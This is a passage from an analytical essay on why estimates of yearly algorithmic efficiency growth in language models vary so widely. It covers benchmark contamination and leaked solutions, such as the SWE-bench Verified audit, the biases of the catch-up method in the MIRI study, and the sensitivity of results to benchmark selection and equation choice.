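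Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. At k = 0.168, this difference equals about twice as much training compute (exp(0.12 / 0.168) = 2.04). Ho and colleagues describe it as a sixth of a year of progress, but at their main rate of 0.55 units a year it is slightly more than a fifth. A sixth would fit the faster rate of 0.689 units a year that they found for the period after April 2024.

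To see whether chance could explain the gap, they repeatedly split the benchmarks into two random groups and measured the difference. They did this with each benchmark in turn as the anchor, which fixes the scale and so must appear in both groups. The p-values, or shares of random splits with a gap at least as large as the original, ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22. They concluded that the data give no statistically significant evidence of gaming or selective reporting.

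The test was too weak to rule out a substantial effect. Assuming a two-sided test with normally distributed errors, a gap of 0.12 units and a p-value of 0.22 imply a standard error of about 0.10 units. With that standard error, a real gap of 0.12 units would reach significance at the 5% level only about one time in four. The gap would have to be about 0.27 units, equivalent to five times more compute, to have an 80% chance of detection. The 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.31 units, so the data are compatible with both no inflation and a sixfold overstatement of compute.

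A more basic problem is that the design could miss inflated scores on the reported benchmarks. If all models' scores on them were inflated by the same amount, the fit could assign those benchmarks a lower difficulty. The anchor doesn't prevent this, because it fixes only its own difficulty. Uniform inflation wouldn't affect estimates of growth rates. But if inflation grew over time, newer models would appear too capable and older ones not capable enough on the reported benchmarks, and the two errors would largely cancel in an average over all models.

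A more useful test would compare trends instead of averages. It would fit the frontier separately on reported and unreported benchmarks and estimate d as the difference between the two values of s. This estimate would miss practice that helps equally on both groups, and it would count real progress as inflation if developers tend to report the skills they have worked hardest to improve. If all 0.12 units were inflation that built up evenly over two years, d would be 0.06 and growth would be overstated by a factor of 1.4.

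### Leaked solutions in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' data, consists of 500 real bugs and feature requests from public software projects. A model solves a problem if its code passes hidden tests taken from the original fix. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, published an audit and stopped reporting scores on it. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct solutions.

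Flawed tests, like wrong answer keys, limit scores and make progress look slower. The flawed problems found in the audit make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months.

Contamination can lift a model above that ceiling. A model trained on the original fix can reproduce the function name that the tests require. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. On one, the model's reasoning included an option that the tests required but the task description did not ask for, and correctly identified the software version that introduced it. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, about as much as the six-month gain. This doesn't prove that the gain came from contamination, because earlier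 models may have solved many of the same problems.

The auditors also had GPT-5 try to extract memorised material from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, using up to 15 conversation turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some problems. The Decoder noted that OpenAI may have had a strategic interest in discrediting a benchmark on which rivals did well, but the audit also found memorised material in OpenAI's own GPT-5.2.

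For the growth rate, the audit shows that the problem exists but doesn't measure d, because it doesn't compare models from different years. The problem's effect on a combined capability score is probably modest. At a steepness of 4, removing 6.2 points from a score of 80.9% lowers a model's result on this benchmark by 0.09 units. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the difference is 0.013 units, equivalent to about 8% more apparent compute.

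OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder leaks in it. Scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. These scores don't show how much of the rise came from better coding and how much from training aimed at a benchmark that developers had just begun to compete on. OpenAI has since audited SWE-bench Pro for flaws as well.

### Fresh questions and recited tests

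Researchers can estimate the effect of leaks by contaminating a model on purpose. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small Qwen model trained partly on three copies of six benchmarks averaged 53.3%, while a version trained on a similar number of clean examples averaged 42.5%. At a steepness of 4, the 10.8-point difference is equivalent to about 1.9 times more compute. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%, so leaks on this scale had a smaller effect than a large amount of ordinary training data.

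Observational comparisons are harder to interpret. *BenchMarker* (2026) reports that models tend to score higher on multiple-choice questions that a web search can find than on other questions from the same benchmarks. Memorisation could explain this, but so could easier questions appearing on more websites. New questions avoid the problem. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test of whether models can reconstruct parts of a question that they could not work out from its meaning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did this much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks.

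*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that score inflation is growing. One of its experiments used Terminal-Bench 4.0, which grades agents on command-line tasks with hidden tests. On nine of 63 tasks (14.3%), Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests. The same happened on one task for Kimi K3, an earlier model from the same developer. If each of the eight additional cases turned a failure into a success, leaks would account for 12.7 percentage points of the newer model's score on these tasks. The true effect could be smaller, because a model can output a leaked requirement and still fail, or larger, because a leaked requirement can help a model without appearing in its output.

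Tests with rewritten tasks had similar results. On 89 coding tasks with slightly changed requirements or starting code, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. At a steepness of 4, these drops are equivalent to dividing compute by 3.8 and 2.6. Part of each drop may have occurred because the new versions were harder. To estimate d, researchers would have to run the same comparison on models from several years and see whether the drop grows with release date.

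The same paper measures leaks in four base models on 20 benchmarks. After answering a question, some of the models wrote out other test questions word for word, along with the reference answers. The researchers then recalculated each model's average score with all such questions marked wrong.

| Base model | Original average (%) | Leaked questions marked wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
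| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The corrected scores understate models' ability on the leaked questions, since a model could surely have solved some of them without having seen them. They also miss leaks that a model doesn't recite exactly. But the reversal in the ranking shows why contamination can matter more for growth rates than its average level suggests. The capability frontier includes only the highest scores, so it tends to include inflated ones. Catch-up estimates have the same weakness, because they use the models that reach a given score with the least compute. In both cases, a few heavily contaminated models can raise the measured rate even if most developers filter their data carefully.

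### When practice counts as progress

There is a good argument for leaving gains from practice in the estimate, because a developer who finds data that teaches a skill more efficiently has improved its methods. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard such training as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to training at altitude before the 1968 Mexico City Olympics. The organisers did not ban the practice, and athletes came to see it as a good way to train. The argument doesn't apply to leaked answers or selective reporting, because neither helps a model solve new problems.

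Whether the argument holds for practice depends on what the growth rate is used for. It holds for predicting benchmark scores, since future models will also have had practice. It mostly holds for estimating when a commercial task will become affordable, if the task closely resembles the benchmark, as fixing bugs resembles SWE-bench. It is much weaker for the question that Cunningham and colleagues study, whether AI could accelerate its own development. That depends on how much better models become at research, and practice at multiple-choice questions may do little to improve their research.

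Long extrapolations also fail if training aimed at the tests can raise scores only once. In the 2024 study, models that had already received such training gained little from more of it. A trend that includes the years when developers adopted this training will overpredict later growth unless they find new sources of improvement.

The argument is weakest for the historical question of how much compute a developer with older methods would have needed. The practice for MMLU consisted of about 30 million tokens, repeated three times. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.1% of the compute for pretraining a model of that size. The older developer could have achieved the resulting gain with this small addition, but the formula would treat the gain as equivalent to 50% more training compute.

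## Which models and benchmarks are included

Even with accurate scores and compute figures, the estimated growth rate depends on which models and benchmarks an analyst includes. The choice of models matters most in the direct method, which estimates efficiency growth without the slope k. The analyst fixes a capability score, finds the first model that reached it, and picks out each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. A line through the logarithms of these record lows over time gives a yearly catch-up rate.

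### Two applications of the direct method

Few models have exactly the same score, so Ho and colleagues grouped them into capability bands 0.3 units wide. They fitted a line for each band with at least three record-setting models, which left ten bands.

| Capability band | Models | Fall in compute needed (times a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.1 | 12 | 5 |
| 0.9 to 1.2 | 11 | 3 |
| 1.2 to 1.5 | 9 | 400 |
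| 1.3 to 1.6 | 7 | 300 |
| 1.4 to 1.7 | 12 | 10 |
| 1.7 to 2.0 | 10 | 40 |
| 1.8 to 2.1 | 8 | 20 |
| 1.9 to 2.2 | 9 | 10 |
| 2.0 to 2.3 | 8 | 2 |
| 2.1 to 2.4 | 6 | 2 |

The median rate is a factor of 10 a year, but the rate depends heavily on where a band begins. Moving the band from 1.3–1.6 to 1.4–1.7 lowers the rate from 300 to 10, although the two bands share two thirds of their range. Because neighbouring bands overlap, the ten results contain much less information than ten independent measurements would.

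The width of the bands also adds error. At k = 0.168, a difference of 0.3 units corresponds to a factor of six in compute (exp(0.3 / 0.168)). The method looks for models with little compute, which tend to lie near the bottom of a band. If the first model in the band lies near the top, the compute needed can appear to fall as much as sixfold even if methods have not improved. Over two years, that would look like efficiency growth of 2.4 times a year.

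*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in December 2025, uses minimum scores instead of bands. For example, a model counts towards the level of 30 if it scores 30 or more on the Artificial Analysis index. The median rate across the levels is 16 times a year. The study's author, Scher, also calculated a weighted geometric mean of the rates, with weights he chose by judgement, and got 57 times a year, which he rounded to 60 in the title.

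Minimum scores avoid the problem at the bottom of a band but create another at the start of each series. GPT-4 scores 21.5 on the index and is the first model in the dataset to reach 5, 10, 15 and 20. Weaker models had surely reached the lowest of these levels earlier, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scores 8.3, has no compute estimate. The series for level 5 therefore starts with the compute of a model that scores four times as high, which makes the later fall in compute look larger than it was. Scher gave levels 5 and 10 less weight than the others, and their exact weights have little effect on the result.

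Level 45 has a far greater effect. Its rate is the extreme value of about 30,000 times a year, and leaving it out lowers the weighted mean from 57 to 25 but barely changes the median.

A series that covers a short period can easily produce an extreme rate, because the calculation extrapolates a small difference to a whole year. At level 50, only two models set records, 36 days apart. Their compute figures differ by about 8%, which gives a rate of 2× per year. If one of the two figures were wrong by a factor of three, the rate would be wrong by a factor of about 70,000 (3 raised to the power 365/36). Scher gave no weight to levels of 50 and above, but he gave level 45, whose series covers less than seven months, as much weight as level 30.

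As a check, he compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on the tests with about a tenth of the training compute (7.8 × 10²³ FLOP against 8.6 × 10²⁴). This implies that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of about 46 per year. He chose the pair partly because both models were close to the efficiency record when they came out, so it is not a random sample.

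The newer Qwen model also reasons at length before answering. It generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. However, it uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, while the older model uses 72 billion, so it probably needed fewer operations in total. In this case, longer answers did not simply shift computation from training to use.

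### Outliers and the dispute over Grok 3

Scher repeated the calculation with different sets of models. The table gives the results, with the main analysis in the second row. Confident, Likely and Speculative are Epoch AI's grades for its compute estimates.

| Models included | Median (times a year) | Weighted mean (times a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Confident only | 13 | 47 |
| Confident and Likely | 16 | 57 |
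| All grades | 70 | 55 |
| Main analysis without Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 | 16 | 44 |
| Releases from July 2024 | 17 | 71 |

The weighted mean seems more stable than the median when Speculative estimates are added only because of the zero weights. With all grades included, Grok 4 becomes the first model to reach levels 50 to 65, and models with much less recorded compute reached the same levels within weeks. The rates at those four levels range from about 150 million to 3 × 10¹⁶ times a year. With equal weights, the geometric mean would be about 34,000 times a year.

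Mistakes in the data can have a similar effect. Early versions of the analysis gave rates such as 200 times a year, because a couple of models, including Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B, had compute figures in Epoch AI's database that Scher later judged to be wrong. He then manually checked some of the models that most affected the lines. The difference between 200 and 57 is 0.55 orders of magnitude, about the full width of the confidence interval for the frontier trend in the main study by Ho and colleagues.

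To test whether the results depended on any single model, he removed the record-setting models one at a time, recalculated the records and refitted the line. Removing a model can add others to the series that had not previously set records. The table shows the range of rates at six of the levels.

| Score level | Rate with all models (times a year) | Lowest rate with one model removed | Highest rate with one model removed |
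|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 1.2 | 10 million |
| 20 | 9 | 8 | 33 |
| 25 | 210 | 50 | 320 |
| 30 | 17 | 14 | 26 |
| 40 | 17 | 9 | 17,000 |
| 45 | 30,000 | 3,300 | 210,000 |

Scher concluded that outliers don't mainly explain the high rates, since most of the lowest rates are still high. That seems right for outliers that push the rate up. But the test also shows that the ordinary-looking results are fragile. At level 40, removing one model raises the rate a thousandfold, probably because the series starts in January 2025 and without its first model would start a month later with Grok 3, which used far more compute. An analyst with a slightly smaller database could have found rates in the thousands at several levels.

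A critic argued in the study's comments that the high rates came mainly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people think the developers of these models used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match these models with less. The critic expected that without them the results would resemble earlier, lower estimates. He also suggested reporting two rates, one for catching up with Grok or Llama and one for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, because a combined figure describes neither case.

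Scher replied that Llama 3.1-405B sets a record only at level 25, where it isn't the most influential model. Grok 3 matters more, but without it the rate at level 45 is still more than 3,000 times a year. Levels 30, 35 and 40 include neither model and have rates of 17 to 26. He repeated the analysis without the two models, which left the median at 16 and lowered the weighted mean from 57 to 44.

The critic conceded that his claim had been wrong. He still thought a fall from 57 to 44 was large from dropping two models, especially since removing Grok 3 probably caused nearly all of it, so he preferred the median. He also agreed that catch-up progress was much faster than 3× a year.

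The critic's other objection still holds after the new calculation. The direct method considers only models with less compute than the previous record, so it can't find rates below 1 that would offset very high rates caused by errors. Rates at individual levels range from about 1 to 30,000, and the critic thought this spread was better evidence of unreliability than the number of models. Given this objection, the median of 16 deserves some trust as a rough estimate, but small differences between medians mean little.

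### Why the lowest of many estimates keeps falling

Choosing the lowest of several uncertain figures makes the result too low on average, and the error grows with the number of figures. Suppose that n models reach a given score and that all of them truly used the same compute F. Each recorded figure has an independent, normally distributed error on a logarithmic scale. The average of the lowest recorded figure is then

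log₁₀ F − σ × m(n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors in orders of magnitude, and m(n) is the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for 5 draws and 2.04 for 30.

If the recorded figures are within a factor of three of the truth 90% of the time, as for Confident estimates, σ is 0.29. Going from 5 to 30 models then lowers the lowest recorded figure by 0.29 × (2.04 − 1.16), about 0.26 orders of magnitude. The compute needed appears to have fallen by a factor of 1.8 over the whole period, even though methods did not improve. The next table shows the lowest recorded figure as a share of the true compute.

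| Number of models | Confident estimates | Likely estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 46% | 20% |
| 10 | 36% | 12% |
| 30 | 26% | 6% |
| 100 | 19% | 3% |

The effect is strongest when a series contains only a few models. From 1 model to 30, the apparent fall is a factor of 3.9 with Confident estimates and about 17 with Likely ones.

The yearly rate also depends on the length of the series. A factor of 1.8 is 1.3 a year over two years, but 2.4 a year over eight months. In the MIRI study, 22 models reached level 40, and the records span about eight months. If all 22 had used the same compute and had Confident estimates, estimation error alone would have lowered the recorded minimum by a factor of about 3.6, or roughly 7 a year. The measured rate was 17. The actual error is probably smaller, because many of the 22 models used far more compute than the record holders and had no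 real chance of setting a record.

Differences in efficiency between developers complicate the calculation. Suppose that true compute also varies from model to model, with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude. Going from 5 to 30 models now lowers the recorded minimum by a factor of 3.2. Errors in the compute estimates account for a factor of only 1.3, and the rest is a real fall in the least compute used. But that fall happened because more developers tried, and the best of 30 attempts usually beats the best of 5. It counts as progress for a regulator who wants to know how little compute somebody needs to build a model with a given capability, but not for a forecaster who wants to know how fast methods improve.

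Errors in benchmark scores make the bias worse, because a small model that reaches the required score by luck can set a record.

Scher acknowledges that very low compute figures set the trend, while very high ones usually have no effect. He tried to limit the problem by giving more weight to levels with many record-setting models. This reduces the effect of any one bad figure but doesn't remove the bias, because a level with many records is also one where many models had a chance to set them.

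A better remedy is to track a fixed percentile of scores instead of the highest score. Zhang and colleagues used the 98th percentile because they found outliers in all model families. Adding more models tends to raise the highest score even if the models themselves don't improve, but it doesn't tend to raise the 98th percentile.

This remedy needs results from many models. Zhang and colleagues had results for about 7,000, many of them variants of the same base model. The MIRI study has 22 models at level 40, so the most efficient 2% would be less than one model. An analyst could follow the most efficient quarter instead, but the result would describe typical good practice rather than the highest efficiency achieved.

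### Models missing from the data

The direct method can use only models with both a score and a compute estimate. In the MIRI study, 89 models that scored at least 5 had a compute estimate of any grade, whereas the author's separate analysis of prices covered 139 models with such scores. For models that scored at least 65, the numbers were 4 and 10. The direct method therefore misses a larger share of models at high scores, where the newest and most capable models are.

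Leaving out closed models can raise or lower the estimated catch-up rate. Scher cites OpenAI's o1, which would have reached Grok 3's score level first and may have used less compute. With a compute figure for o1, the series would start lower and fall less steeply. The critic expected the opposite effect to be more common, because omitting an efficient model late in a series makes the measured fall too small.

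Databases also leave out many small models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) used Epoch AI's list of notable models to forecast how many models would exceed various compute thresholds. A model qualifies for the list if it is highly cited, cost more than a million dollars to train, has more than a million monthly users, achieved a record result or has clear historical importance. Large models usually qualify on cost alone, but small ones have to be unusually good or popular, so the list misses more models the further they are below the frontier. Epoch AI's *Model counts* gives a rough estimate that, at a threshold such as 10²³ FLOP, the total number of published models could easily be four times as high as its projections, which cover only notable models.

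For the direct method, missing models do little harm if their share stays constant. Raising the number of models from 30 to 120 lowers the record by a factor of about 1.4 if the errors are those of Confident estimates, and the effect on the trend is smaller if the same share was missing earlier. A share that changes over time is a more serious problem. Kumar and Manning left out the data for 2024 because the list lags behind new releases by several months and was probably incomplete for that year. An analyst who includes recent data may miss the latest efficient models and underestimate the catch-up rate. If coverage of small models improved over time, the analyst would tend to overestimate the rate.

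A regression across all models can also underestimate the slope k if the data omit weak small models but include weak large ones, because small models then look too capable for their compute. This could be one reason small models appear so efficient for their date. It probably affects Ho and colleagues' main estimate less, because they took k from comparisons within well-known families, whose smaller members are less likely to be missing. Their full dataset is also less restricted than Epoch AI's notable list, since only a little over half of the models in it are on that list.

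They also had to decide how many benchmark results a model needed to be included. Admitting models with only three results left most capability scores much the same but produced more outliers. A few outliers have little effect on an average over all models, but they can easily be counted as records by a method that tracks extreme scores.

### The most capable models or the most efficient ones

Ho and colleagues' main estimate is that efficiency grew about 6-fold a year, based on the algorithmic quality b of models at the capability frontier. They also calculated the trend for models that set a new record for b, whatever their capability. Among these models, efficiency grew about 9-fold a year, with estimates from 3-fold to 40-fold.

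| Slope k from | Capability frontier (times a year) | Frontier of algorithmic quality (times a year) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 5 (2 to 10) | 8 (6 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 4 (1 to 10) | 4 (3 to 6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20 (7 to 50) | 30 (20 to 40) |
| All models, no date | 2.7 (1.1 to 6.5) | 3.5 (2.6 to 4.8) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The intervals for the frontier of algorithmic quality are narrower but not more trustworthy. A series of records can only rise, so its points lie close to a rising line even if they partly reflect error. The intervals for the most capable models are wider because b can fall from one model to the next.

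Some of the difference between 6 and 9 may come from choosing extreme values. Since b equals C − k ln F, underestimating a model's compute raises its b and makes it more likely to set a record. If the number of models competing for the record rose from 5 to 30 over two and a half years, the same calculation as for the lowest compute figure shows that Confident errors would multiply the measured rate by about 1.3 a year and Likely errors by about 1.6. The ratio of 9 to 6 is 1.5, so errors in the compute estimates could explain the whole difference.

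It could also be real, because the developers with the most efficient methods may not be the ones with the largest budgets, and their methods may have improved faster. The capability frontier is the better choice for forecasting what leading companies will build because it follows the models those companies trained. The frontier of algorithmic quality suits estimates of how much the best available methods have improved, provided that a method that works well in a small model would work equally well in a large one.

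### Distilled models

Including distilled models lowered Ho and colleagues' estimate of efficiency growth at the capability frontier only slightly, from about 6 to about 5 times a year, but made the yearly rise in b less certain. The 95% interval for that rise is 0.0 to 0.5 units, which corresponds to efficiency growth of between 1 and about 22 times a year. The central estimate moved little because many distilled models are cheaper, weaker versions of frontier models. They rarely have the highest score when they come out, so they seldom enter the trend.

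Distilled models, which are small models that learn from a larger model's outputs, are likely to set the records in the direct method because the analyst searches for the least compute needed to reach a given score. Suppose that distillation lowered the least compute by a factor of 10 over two years and that other improvements lowered it by a factor of 5 each year. The measured catch-up rate would be 16 times a year (5 × √10), as in the MIRI study, but about two fifths of a developer's apparent yearly gain on a logarithmic scale would depend on having a stronger model to learn from.

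Scher thinks excluding distilled models is wrong in principle, because developers will by default use existing models to help train new ones. The argument is a good one when applied to catch-up progress, since a company that wants to match last year's best model can often learn from it directly. It is weaker if the best developers restrict access to their models, and Scher mentions a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

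The case for excluding distilled models is stronger for effective compute because, as Epoch AI notes, distillation alone doesn't let developers reach higher capabilities with the compute they already have. A tenfold compute saving from distillation is therefore not equivalent to a training run ten times larger at the frontier. Excluding distilled models from frontier estimates and including them in catch-up estimates would fit both definitions, but this is possible only where developers disclose which models they distilled.

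### Different sets of benchmarks

The benchmarks determine which models count as equally capable. To test how much the choice of benchmarks matters, Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random share of the benchmarks, refitting all the capabilities and recalculating the frontier trend. The median trend was 0.54 units a year, close to the original 0.55, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

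At k = 0.168, that range corresponds to effective-compute growth of 13 to 45 times a year, a spread of 0.54 orders of magnitude. The confidence interval for the frontier trend gives a slightly wider range, 15 to 54 times a year. The two ranges partly reflect the same noise, so adding them as independent errors would count some of it twice.

The calculation may also exaggerate the effect, because it changes s but holds k fixed. Removing benchmarks can stretch or compress the whole capability scale. If all differences between models grow by 10%, both s and k rise by 10% and effective-compute growth stays the same. To measure the effect, an analyst would have to re-estimate k for each selection of benchmarks and calculate the spread of s / k.

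However, random selections from one collection overlap. If each selection keeps half of the benchmarks, the results vary roughly as much as they would across entirely new collections of the same kind and size. If each keeps 80%, they vary only about half that much. Random selection also can't correct a bias in the collection itself. Ho and colleagues suspect that their collection leans towards subjects such as maths and reasoning, and if it does, nearly every selection from it leans the same way.

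The subjects that benchmarks test can make a large difference to the estimate. An index of the four benchmarks on which Zhang and colleagues found little change over time would show little efficiency growth, while an index of mostly hard maths problems would show a lot. The same study found that base models already score close to the limit on tests of knowledge such as MMLU-Pro, but far below it on maths and on following instructions. Adding knowledge tests to an index therefore reduces the measured gain from post-training, and adding maths tests increases it.

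Results from September 2026 show that the choice of benchmarks can change which models are on the capability frontier. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the full capabilities index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On a version limited to software engineering, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167, so Astra is on the frontier for the full index but not for software. On a version limited to maths, Astra scores 170, a record. If a point means the same on the maths and software versions, the 6-point difference between Astra's scores is equivalent to a factor of 2.5 in compute at the slope of 6.5 points that Cunningham and colleagues found.

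The estimate depends on how benchmarks are weighted as well as which ones are selected. Ho and colleagues fitted benchmark averages, so MMLU, with roughly 16,000 questions, counts as a single result, as does a benchmark with a few hundred. Splitting a benchmark in two therefore gives it extra weight. Suppose that a model has results on seven equally weighted benchmarks, and that the frontier rises by 0.80 units a year on one of them and 0.50 on the other six. The combined trend is about 0.54 units a year. If the first benchmark is split, it accounts for two of eight results, which raises the trend to 0.575 and effective-compute growth from a factor of 25 to a factor of 31 a year.

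This is a modest error for one split, but an index can contain several groups of related tests. By contrast, Ho and colleagues found that using a different benchmark as the anchor changed the capability estimates very little.

The Artificial Analysis index in the MIRI study gives equal weight to ten benchmarks. A gain of ten percentage points on any of them adds one point to the index, even though that gain may be easy on one test and almost impossible on another. Scher also notes that the index contains many recent tests in which models use tools to complete tasks. Developers had hardly trained models from 2023 for such tasks, so old models get low scores partly because the index measures skills that few people wanted from them at the time.

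He defends this choice by arguing that people will mostly care about the tasks that matter to them now. The choice is reasonable for estimating how little compute developers will soon need to match today's best models. It is less suitable for measuring how much general ability has improved, since developers had different aims for the first models in a series than for the later ones.

### Where the trend starts

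Adding about 100 benchmark results from before 2023 lowered Ho and colleagues' estimate of the frontier trend from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year, which roughly halves estimated effective-compute growth. The older results come from a handful of models, which makes their capabilities uncertain. In the longer dataset, GPT-4 is about 0.6 units above GPT-3, and GPT-5 is about 1.0 above GPT-4. An error in the few results for GPT-3 would affect the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 much more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

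A later start date, by contrast, raises the estimate. Ho and colleagues also fitted a trend whose slope changes once, and the best fit put the change in April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 afterward. With k held at 0.168, these slopes correspond to effective-compute growth of 8 and 60 times a year. The start date therefore affects the estimate more than the random choice of benchmarks does.

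A one-time gain may be part of the reason. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models were about ten times as compute-efficient as their predecessors on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH. A single tenfold gain multiplies the annual growth rate by 3.2 in a trend that covers two years, but by only 1.6 in one that covers five. The shorter trend will predict future growth better only if developers keep finding gains of that size.

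The median in the MIRI study is much less sensitive to the start date, at 17 times a year for releases from July 2024 and 16 for the full period. Artificial Analysis labels the scores of some older models as estimates, without clearly explaining how it obtained them, while most recent scores come from its own tests. Since the median is nearly the same with the later start, these older scores probably don't explain the high catch-up rate. But the two periods overlap heavily, because the series for levels 25 and above begin in July 2024 or later in both.

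A comparison over a longer period gives a lower rate. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU. Converting the score difference into compute using the trend for older GPT models gives efficiency growth of 2 to 5 times a year. This is one pair of models on one benchmark, and MMLU's low ceiling may hide part of the newer model's advantage. The comparison still suggests that rates of 16 times a year or more describe the period since 2023 better than the five years as a whole.

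## The assumed shape of the relationship between compute, time and scores

Even with perfect data, analysts would have to choose an equation. The calculations so far assume that capability rises by a fixed amount, k, for each unit of log compute, that frontier capability rises linearly over time, and that benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve. Other equations can fit the same data about as well but give very different growth rates.

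### One dataset and 90 equations

The clearest measurement of this error comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which predates the work on combining benchmarks. The study fitted many equations to one dataset, which had usable figures for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on three collections of text (WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank). Each model's result is its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rather than a score on a set of questions. Anson Ho also led the 2025 study that estimated the slope k, so the year distinguishes the two studies below.

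The 2024 study starts from a known scaling law, in which loss falls as a model gets more parameters (N) and more training tokens (D), and adds the effect of time:

L = E + A × e^(−pt) / N^u + B × e^(−qt) / D^v

E is the loss that no model can avoid, t is the number of years since a reference date, and u and v determine how fast loss falls with more parameters and data. The rates p and q shrink the two terms each year, as if newer methods gave a model more parameters and data than it really has. Training compute is about 6ND, so the two gains multiply:

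efficiency growth = exp(p / u + q / v)

This has the same structure as exp(Δb / k), with yearly improvement divided by the return to scale, and it is just as sensitive to the denominator. In the preferred version of the equation, nearly all the progress is in the data term, with q = 0.038 and v = 0.030, so efficiency grows about 3.5 times a year. With the other values held fixed, raising v by one standard error (0.010) reduces this to 2.6, and lowering v by the same amount increases it to 6.6.

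Ho and colleagues tried 15 versions of the equation. Some had a separate rate of progress for each benchmark, some had no progress in N or in D, and one had different exponents for transformers. They tried each version with six strengths of a penalty on large values of the equation's parameters, which made 90 combinations. They compared the combinations using leave-one-out cross-validation. For each combination, they fitted the equation to all the models except one, predicted the missing model's loss, repeated this for every model and averaged the squared errors.

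With the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3). A halving time of T months means that efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year, which here is 3.9, with a range of 2.1 to 12. Pooling the estimates from different versions gave a median halving time of 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5. This is a factor of 3.0 a year, with a range of 1.4 to about 130.

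The interval is 0.77 orders of magnitude wide for the preferred version of the equation and 1.96 for the pooled estimates, so allowing for doubt about the equation made it about two and a half times as wide. Some of the extra width probably comes from noisier estimates in some versions rather than from differences in their central values.

The abstract of Ho and colleagues' March 2024 preprint, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, made this uncertainty easy to miss. It gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the doubling time of efficiency, based only on the preferred version, which then gave 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3). Pooling the ten best combinations had already given 1.5 to 17.6 months. The abstract's interval implies that efficiency grew by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year, while the pooled interval implies a factor of 1.6 to about 260.

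Before publication, the researchers corrected errors in the data and changed how they pooled the results. They had pooled the ten best combinations of equation and penalty, which could include the same equation several times with different penalties. They instead used each equation once, with its best penalty. The published abstract gives the pooled interval, rounded to 2 to 22 months.

The published paper calls the pooled interval a 90% interval in the abstract and a 95% interval in the results. The 90% label is almost certainly right, because a footnote comparing the new results with the preprint's 95% intervals gives a wider range, 0.9 to 24.6 months. That range corresponds to efficiency growth of 1.4 to about 10,000 times a year. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the very fast rates and report them for transparency.

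They also checked several changes that the 15 versions don't cover. The table shows the results with 90% intervals. The last column is calculated from the halving times.

| Change to the preferred version | Halving time (months) | Efficiency growth (times a year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) | 3.9 (2.1 to 12) |
| Add an unavoidable loss, E | 5.4 (2.4 to 10.8) | 4.7 (2.2 to 32) |
| Add an effect of vocabulary size | 5.5 (2.6 to 11.8) | 4.5 (2.0 to 25) |
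| Allow for similar errors within a paper | 4.5 (1.5 to 9.9) | 6.3 (2.3 to 260) |

The definition of D has a larger effect. Ho and colleagues prefer to count only the tokens in the training dataset, because some older models were trained on the same data hundreds of times and later repeats improve a model little. Counting every token the model processed, including repeats, cuts the estimated halving time to 3.0 months, which raises estimated efficiency growth from 3.9 to 16 times a year. A third definition, which gives repeats less weight, gives a halving time of 3.4 or 5.8 months, depending on how the researchers treat models with an unknown number of repeats.

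### Why a good fit doesn't settle the rate

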